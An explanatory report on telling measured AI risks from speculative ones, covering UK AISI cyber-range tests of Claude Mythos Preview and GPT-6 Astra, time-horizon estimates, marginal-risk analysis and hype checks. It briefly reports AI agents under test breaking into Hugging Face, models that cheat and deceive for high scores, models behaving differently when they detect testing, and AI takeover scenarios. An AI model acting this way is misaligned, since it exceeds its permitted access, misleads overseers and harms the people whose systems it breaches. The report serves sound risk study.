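# Telling measurable AI risks from speculative ones

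## What makes an AI risk concrete or speculative

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence may cause through misuse, malfunction or its effects on society at large. The term covers harms supported by very different amounts of evidence. Criminals already use AI to run scams, a British government institute has tested the hacking ability of new models since 2023, and some researchers argue that future systems could take control of the world out of human hands. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, reports strong evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities, but only modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that would come from future abilities. A risk is concrete to the extent that somebody has measured it. A claim about a risk is speculative when it rests on an argument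 or a scenario without measurements to support it yet, though it may still be true.

Two claims from 2026 sit near opposite ends of the range from concrete to speculative. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In November, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to run safety at the US government's main AI agency, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that human resistance would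 be about as useful as one person trying to stop the US Army, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

The claim about the network rests on a count. The institute built the network, fixed the number of attempts and recorded how far each one got. This let it repeat the exercise with a later version of the model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute also knew that the result didn't extend to networks with active defenders, because the test network had none.

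Christiano's claim about AI takeover also draws on measurements, though none of them measures takeover itself. He pointed to a benchmark of freelance jobs lasting about ten hours, on which the share of acceptable AI work rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He also cited a burst of AI results in mathematics in October and an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out the steps from this evidence to takeover: AI starts to automate AI research, capabilities jump, and training methods that reward high scores go on producing models that cheat and deceive to get them. Each step may be right, but each is an inference. Christiano said in Toronto that he has no mathematical model and that any figure expresses a subjective opinion.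 His own figure is roughly 50% if the industry builds AI as fast as it possibly can, which he does not expect. Infobae noted that in September he had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

Other researchers give similar estimates. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, estimates a one-in-three chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation, which he calls an intuitive assessment in NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Max Tegmark of MIT thinks losing control of AI within the next few decades is far more likely than not if the AI race continues unchecked. These estimates don't form a range of expert opinion because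 they concern different events, periods and conditions. There is also no record against which to check any of them.

### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers distinguish hazard, harm and risk, which arguments about AI tend to conflate. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Harm is the damage itself: deaths, lost money, distress, or a loss of people's freedom to run their own lives. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats dangerous capabilities as the hazard, because the same biological knowledge can serve a medical researcher or a weapon maker. In Chin's example, the hazard is a model with weapons-relevant skills, the event is the release of a chemical or biological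 agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death, so a great deal has to happen before the hazard leads to harm.

Capability tests measure only the first step in the chain from what a model can do to the harm that results. Other industries set limits on the probability of the harm itself. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight hour, and the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds on capability instead, requiring extra safeguards once a model reaches a given level of performance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the context, including who the attackers are. Even if a model breaks into a test network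 every time, the number of real companies that lose data next year will depend on who has access to the model, what they want, and how well the companies defend themselves.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they have. An uplift study gives some participants the model, gives others a baseline such as ordinary internet search, and compares their results. A model can score high on an exam yet provide no uplift if people could easily find the answers by searching.

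### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds to what would have happened without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) offered a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Critics feared that these models would help people make biological weapons by giving accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet, and cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over internet access in finding it. Those studies tested the models available at the time, so their results may not hold for later ones.

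The framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how much of that harm already occurs and what defences exist against it. The analyst then gives evidence that the models add to the harm, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published analyses of misuse with these steps, they found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show added risk, though they did not conclude that the analyses were wrong. They also thought the framework explained why the debate had been so bad-tempered, since people were analysing different steps while assuming they were all answering the same question.

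They judged the marginal risk low in one of their two worked cases, software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and nobody had evidence of malicious users succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable in the other case, sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open model can be tuned to depict a particular person and run on a phone or laptop, users can remove its guardrails, and victims had already come forward.

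Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on security flaws depended on their stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, that assumption looks doubtful. The website AI as Normal Technology, named after a 2025 essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, now calls it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance, and acknowledges having underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in cybersecurity. A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs to be dated and later rechecked.

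Measuring a risk also requires a fixed baseline. AI developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines allow a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises while each comparison looks harmless. If each of five releases is 10% riskier than the one before, the fifth is about 60% riskier than the starting point.

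Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They exclude AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative, so the method was not meant to settle a claim like Christiano's.

### Five levels of evidence

It helps to ask how close a claim's evidence comes to actual harm. The five levels below were created for this report, and no standards body uses them.

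| Level of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| An argued scenario | Christiano reasons that AI systems could seize control within three years. |
| A test of a model | Claude Mythos Preview completes an attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. |
| Measured help to people | Two studies from 2024 find no significant advantage over the internet in gathering information for a biological attack, as Kapoor and colleagues note. |
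| Documented use | Criminal and state-linked groups use general-purpose AI in their hacking operations, according to Bengio and colleagues. |
| Measured harm | A single bot on the messaging service Telegram produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women, a count that Kapoor and colleagues cite. |

The levels are ordered by how close they are to harm, not by how bad the harm would be. Evidence at one level does not guarantee evidence at the level before it. For example, criminals may use a chatbot every day and gain nothing from it, which would be documented use with no measured help. Measured harm is the rarest kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues regard AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery as well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Even the Telegram figure only counts images, not what happened to the women in them.

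Argued scenarios vary widely in quality. Chin complains that people mostly discuss extinction from AI in vague terms, without explaining step by step how present systems could lead to it. Writing out the steps gives critics specific claims to attack and researchers specific claims to test, though it does not measure anything. Christiano devoted his second Toronto lecture to such an account, covering the advantages he thinks AI systems would have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons.

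People can agree on what happened and still disagree about what it means. The Hugging Face break-in is documented, but there are at least two readings of it. Christiano and Wiblin present it as following nearly the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim for full control. AI as Normal Technology treats it as a security failure that known control methods would have prevented. Both readings are arguments about what more capable agents will do, and neither is backed by a measurement.

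### Measurability, severity and addressability

A risk's measurability is how well current methods can observe its size and trend, and its severity is how much damage it would do. Suppose a type of fraud costs a country about $50 million a year, a figure auditors know to within 10%. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that informed estimates of its yearly probability range from one in a million to one in a hundred. The expected loss from the catastrophe is then between $1 million and $10 billion a year, or between a fiftieth of the fraud's cost and 200 times that cost. The fraud isn't necessarily the larger problem just because it is better measured, and uncertainty about the catastrophe doesn't justify setting its expected loss at either zero or $10 billion.

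How hard a risk is to measure often has little to do with its size. Some events are rare or have never happened. In other cases evidence exists but stays private. Christiano described how three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and reached a conclusion close to his own, but could not publish the results. Tests can also mislead, because models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring score may only reflect how a model behaves when tested. Incident databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that the incidents reported may be the ones that drew the most publicity.

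A third property is addressability, which is how much a known measure, taken by an identifiable party, would reduce the risk. If AI as Normal Technology is right about Hugging Face, that kind of incident is highly addressable, because the measure exists and OpenAI should have taken it. Non-consensual sexual imagery is harder to address, although its harms are plain. Nobody can recall the models already on people's laptops, so the remaining options are to pursue the specially tuned versions and the platforms that spread the pictures. Takeover has low addressability by Christiano's account, because he does not think anyone can yet rely on the available fixes for models that cheat.

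### Why limits on scaling matter to the risks

Scaling limits are whatever might stop developers from improving models by making them bigger, such as a shortage of data or electricity. The usual lists of AI risks omit them, but they matter to anyone weighing those risks, partly because they can be measured. Researchers can count chips and power stations, and they can fit scaling laws, which are formulas that link a model's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it.

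These limits also affect how quickly the other risks could develop. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate sharply, and a forecast of takeover within three years makes sense only if progress does not slow much. BetaKit reported that Christiano accepts that the present pace cannot last indefinitely but sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years. A sudden stop would also do damage, because developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres in the belief that more computing power will keep paying off. If it stopped paying off, whoever financed that spending would bear the losses.

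### Three positions

People in this debate differ over what to do before evidence arrives. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends identifying specific risks and building defences against each, starting with AI-driven hacking, where the evidence is now strong enough for urgent action, and extending to biological and military risks. Christiano and Wiblin represent those who think waiting is dangerous. Christiano would probably slow development now, because the security and governance needed to slow it later do not exist yet. Stadelmann, in *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, thinks that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from problems such as dependence on AI and monopoly power, and that purely hypothetical dangers must not drive policy. His case rests on the judgement that no plausible scientific path to superintelligence exists, which is also a matter of argument.

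## How AI hacking ability is tested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability in two main ways. It gives models a suite of short tasks that each test a particular skill, and it has them attack a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, from beginning to end. Both methods test the model, so they don't measure the number of victims or how much a model helps a human criminal.

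### Short tasks

In a short task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. The tasks follow a format called "capture the flag", which human hackers use for training and contests. The solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A computer can check the answer, so AISI can give every new model the same tasks several times. The tasks cover finding flaws in software, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites, and cryptography.

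AISI uses 70 of the full suite's 96 tasks to compare models over time, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Eighteen of the 70 suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task and may use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a limit called the token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, usually a little shorter than a word.

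Scores have risen quickly. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported from AISI's figures that models solved apprentice-level tasks about half the time at the end of 2025, up from under 10% two years earlier. No model could solve any expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved such tasks 73% of the time.

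### From scores to a time horizon

Percentages like these are hard to compare across years, because easy tasks stop being informative as models improve. AISI therefore also calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long human experts need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method, which has five steps.

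1. AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.
2. It runs the model on every task and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It relates success to task length. The usual curve for this kind of data is the logistic, in which *t* is the human time in minutes and *p(t)* is the model's chance of success:

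 p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b × log₂ t)))

The values of *a* and *b* are those that best fit the recorded successes. A higher *a* means a more capable model, and a higher *b* means the success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

4. It reads off the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so the bracket a − b × log₂ t must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for *t* gives the horizon:

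 t₈₀ = 2^((a − ln 4) / b)

5. It repeats this for successive models and fits an exponential through the horizons of the most capable model at each date. If H₀ is the horizon at the start, *m* the number of months since then and *D* the doubling time, the curve is:

 H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m / D)

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI, this means that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

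A model with a 16-minute horizon can still solve some longer tasks. If *b* is 1, a value picked only for illustration, the model would solve about 97% of four-minute tasks, 37% of one-hour tasks and 3% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 50% success would be about 42 minutes, so two horizons can be compared only if they use the same success rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Over two years, the horizon would become 8 times as long at the earlier rate and about 34 times as long at the later one.

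Seven months after September 2025 was April 2026, when AISI first reported on Mythos Preview. From Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the two rates project the following horizons for that month:

16 × 2^(7 / 8) ≈ 29 minutes

16 × 2^(7 / 4.7) ≈ 45 minutes

Mythos Preview far exceeded both projections. It solved all six of the suite's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the same token budget. Eight hours is more than ten times the faster projection. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the trend tracks the best model at each time and the projections started from Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best hacker of its time. But even a starting point of 32 minutes would have given a projection of only an hour and a half. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that AISI tested in the same period, solved five of the six tasks every time, and the sixth every time once AISI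 removed the token cap. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and commentators have disputed how large a step Mythos Preview was.

### Where the time horizon is weak

AISI gives no exact horizon for Mythos Preview because the tasks in its test suite weren't long enough to measure one. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and estimating the task length at which success falls to 80% requires some failures. This is saturation, when scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates models. AISI can say that the horizon is long, but models with horizons of two days and two weeks would score about the same on this suite.

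Without a cap on tokens, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But because of the cap and the simple set of tools given to the models, the scores understate what a better-funded user would get. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the cap, and expects that performance would keep improving beyond that. Newer models gain the most from a larger budget, so the cap probably understates their ability more than it did that of earlier models.

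Six long tasks is also a very small sample. A model that could solve only 70% of all possible eight-hour hacking tasks would still be able to solve all six in a random sample about 12% of the time. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might contain long tasks that are harder or easier for models, which would lower or raise the estimate. It has few human timings for those six tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower.

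The fitted trend also rests on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evaluation organisation METR estimates time horizons for software engineering, and AISI calculates that these estimates imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This agreement supports the estimated pace more than the method, since both organisations measure against human working time and would share any error that comes from doing so. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model and says that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

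### Cyber ranges

Even a perfect score on short tasks would not show whether a model can combine those skills. Real attacks involve dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks. In the February talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had moved from adapting public contest problems to building its own networks because the contest problems were unrealistic, were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

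Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on a range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. AISI records how many steps it completes for a given number of tokens, so even a failed attempt yields a measurement. The step count doesn't show why a model got stuck, which may be because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task.

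In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview also finished it in 3 of 10, and the later version in 6 of 10. The later version was the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, and 6 in 10 with one from about 31% to 83%, so luck alone could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

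Both ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

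### Zero Energy

AISI then set out to build something harder. Its most difficult range so far, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its security. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the protections included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the machines.

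The largest change was that Zero Energy's designers tried to leave no way into the network. In The Last Ones, AISI had planted a route, so the model had to find something its examiners already knew about. In Zero Energy, the models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrator control over the research division's Windows systems.

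AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The table lists them beside the spring results.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
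| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. OpenAI made all three models tested on Zero Energy and released them between July and November 2026, so results went from no successes to success on every completed attempt within a few months. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

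The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its twelve successes in twelve attempts are unlikely to be a fluke, but they don't prove that it always succeeds, since a true success rate of about 75% could also produce them.

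AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the systems they faced, design experiments to test those hypotheses, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in any earlier range. News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the findings supported OpenAI's classification of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework.

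### The caveats, and which way they point

The main caveat is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. The models still had no credentials and no internet access. The results are therefore good evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence of whether it could get in. AISI plans to correct the fault and test the two starting positions separately.

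Several other features of the test made the models' job easier than a real attack would be:

- AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, which the public versions have.
- No security team watched the network, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to alarms.
- AISI had switched off one of the protections built into Windows, because it did not work well inside the simulation.
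- The machines ran software updates from before September 2026.
- The goal was narrow. A criminal would usually also have to find and remove data, or extort money, before anyone noticed.

The effect of the network's size and type is harder to judge. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It also has no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that accumulates in a working business. A larger network would slow an attacker down, but forgotten equipment and careless users often let attackers in, so a real company might be harder or easier to break into than Zero Energy.

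The test understates the models' abilities in other ways. AISI thinks that better tools around the model, a larger budget or a human to steer it could improve the results, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy provides no estimate of this uplift.

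Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, sets them challenges on real software and hardware in a benchmark called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "elite". GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run on Zero Energy, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges here. It also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the tasks people find difficult are not always the ones that stop a model. This is also a problem for time horizons, which use human working time as a measure of difficulty.

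### When the testers guess too low

AISI spent five months working on the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two did the first time the institute used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. AISI now warns that, at this pace, models may become able to solve new ranges before the institute finishes building them.

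This forecast underestimated the pace of progress, and it was the second to do so that year. AISI's February trend had also proved too slow within about two months. People who discuss AI risk often worry about exaggeration, and testers do have a reason to draw attention to a new and alarming result. But both of these forecasts came from people with early access to models, long experience of testing and no obvious motive to play down the danger. The two misses show that a cautious-sounding forecast can be as wrong as an alarming one. They do not establish a rule, and a forecaster who responded by doubling every estimate could easily overshoot.

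Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it cannot rank the successors by success rate because both have a perfect score. It can still compare their speed and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly ahead on both. AISI intends to run models from other developers on the range, and they too may differ only in speed and cost.

### The government's response

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded the same day in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He called the result a significant step up, but Help Net Security reports that he also said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks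 on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

That last statement goes beyond the test. Nobody has tried the models on a sample of British companies and counted the break-ins. Haigh inferred his claim from the models' measured ability and the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many networks are run. That is a reasonable inference from an informed source, but he could not put a number on the share.

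He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also recommended removing systems from the internet unless they need to be there, installing security updates within hours instead of days, watching continuously for intruders, keeping tested backups, and replacing any exposed system that its owner can't update or monitor. According to Engadget, Haigh said that only the urgency of this advice was new. The risk is fairly easy to address compared with AI risks in general, because the measures exist and network owners are the ones who must take them, although many of those owners have had the same advice for years.

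### How far behind are open-weight models?

The tests so far concern models that run on their developers' servers, where the developers can monitor users, block requests and close accounts. Developers who release a model's weights permanently give up most of those controls. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards.

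AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the short tasks, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. It did worse on The Last Ones, where it fell short of a model released seven months earlier. AISI's overall estimate in mid-2026 was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. By December, Haigh was citing a lag of 4 to 6 months from AISI's reporting.

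Attacks also get cheaper as the ability spreads to more models. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is weaker at hacking, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of 4 to 6 months would put a comparable open model in the spring of 2027. The older range of 6 to 10 months would put it between May and September. Haigh said such abilities would probably reach open models during 2027, and the evidence does not support a more precise forecast. The lag is an average of how long open models have taken to catch up in the past, and AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether they would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.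 The estimate rests mainly on two open models, and AISI considers the comparison on ranges weaker evidence than the one on short tasks because there are so few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than estimated.

### Defended, live systems

In one experiment, AISI came closer to testing models on a live system. It had several models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own computing platform, which engineers use to try out changes before releasing them to users. AISI reports that one model, using less than £150 in tokens, found a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The institute's engineers could follow the chain but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the weakness, and the platform was in real use.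 But AISI had authorised the test, and a real intruder would have to do the same thing without permission and without being noticed.

Neither short tasks nor ranges have measured how well a model's hacking ability carries over to an attack on a real company. The attacker would have to get around the model's safeguards or find a model without any, gain a first foothold, and then avoid or outrun the people whose job is to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over Zero Energy. A good security team might investigate an alarm, disconnect a machine or reset the passwords in that time, but 15 hours may be plenty at a company where nobody looks at the alarms until Monday. AISI intends to add active defences to its ranges, which would show how much a human or automated response slows a model down. For now, evidence about defended networks has to come from real attacks on them by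 criminals and states.

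## How to tell a real gain in ability from hype

The first public claims about a new AI model usually come from the company that sells it. Companies call many of their releases breakthroughs, whether or not the new model can do much more than the last one, so readers need other evidence of a real gain. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic made a large claim for it in April 2026, security experts disputed that claim, and enough data appeared over the next two months to check the claim piece by piece.

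Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced "a leap" in the ability to find software weaknesses and work out how to exploit them. The company said its model had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to more than 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

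These examples are good evidence that the model can find difficult flaws. They are weaker evidence of a leap over earlier models, because nobody had tried an earlier model on the same code with the same budget. Anthropic did compare Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a benchmark called CyberGym, but Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum that the test could not show how far ahead it was.

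### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's claim about Mythos' cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) splits the claim into two parts. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness, such as a place where a program copies data into memory without checking that it fits. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into an attack, for instance by finding the exact data that makes the program run the attacker's commands instead of just crashing. An attacker needs both abilities, but a defender often needs only the first, since a programmer can repair a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

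To measure exploitation, Epoch gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and combined them into one index. The general method behind Epoch's indices, which it modified here, gives each model *m* a single ability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α. It then searches for the values that best reproduce the published scores:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

This lets researchers compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Benchmarks that every strong model passes have little effect on the estimates for those models, because the curve is almost flat near its maximum.

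Epoch fitted a straight line to index scores since early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of it. On that trend, a model of the same ability would have arrived around November 2026. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, or July 2026 to May 2027, so the model is ahead of the trend even at the low end. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

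Much of the jump comes from a few hard tests, two of which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). One is ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It contains 41 flaws from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an attack. A program checks how far the attack gets on a ladder of 16 steps. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program inside the browser process. Mythos Preview got that far on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so on any of them with the same tools.

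ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and several partners, tests models on 898 flaws, with a limit of two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. The creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way. Epoch therefore treated 65% as the maximum score, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to about 27%.

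Neither test shows what the model would do to a typical company. In both, the model starts with a flaw that someone else has already found, and ExploitGym's main results come from runs with common security protections switched off. Anthropic also ran the Claude models itself, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts. Still, these limitations don't easily explain a gap as large as 157 to 15, and the two models were given the same flaws and the same time limit.

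The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had been hard to see for two reasons. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the older tests. Some testers also had an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Sceptics who called the two models equal had often relied on accurate results from the early version.

### Why the surge in reported flaws settles less

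Discovery is harder to judge. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted real flaws instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The surge coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, and the counts were probably going to rise further because flaws take time to reach the public records.

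The number of flaws found depends on how much people search as well as on how good their tools are:

flaws found = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar

If spending had also risen to 3.6 times its usual level, the tools could have produced May's figure without improving. Nobody has published the spending figures, but Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own defensive programme. The surge could therefore reflect a better model, a bigger search or both.

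There is also evidence that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The security executive Phil Venables told Axios, in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), that companies that panicked over lacking access to Mythos ran GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their own code and found plenty of flaws. One researcher with early access to Mythos told AJ Vicens of Reuters in May that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". The researcher also said that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt, which lowers the skill a user needs.

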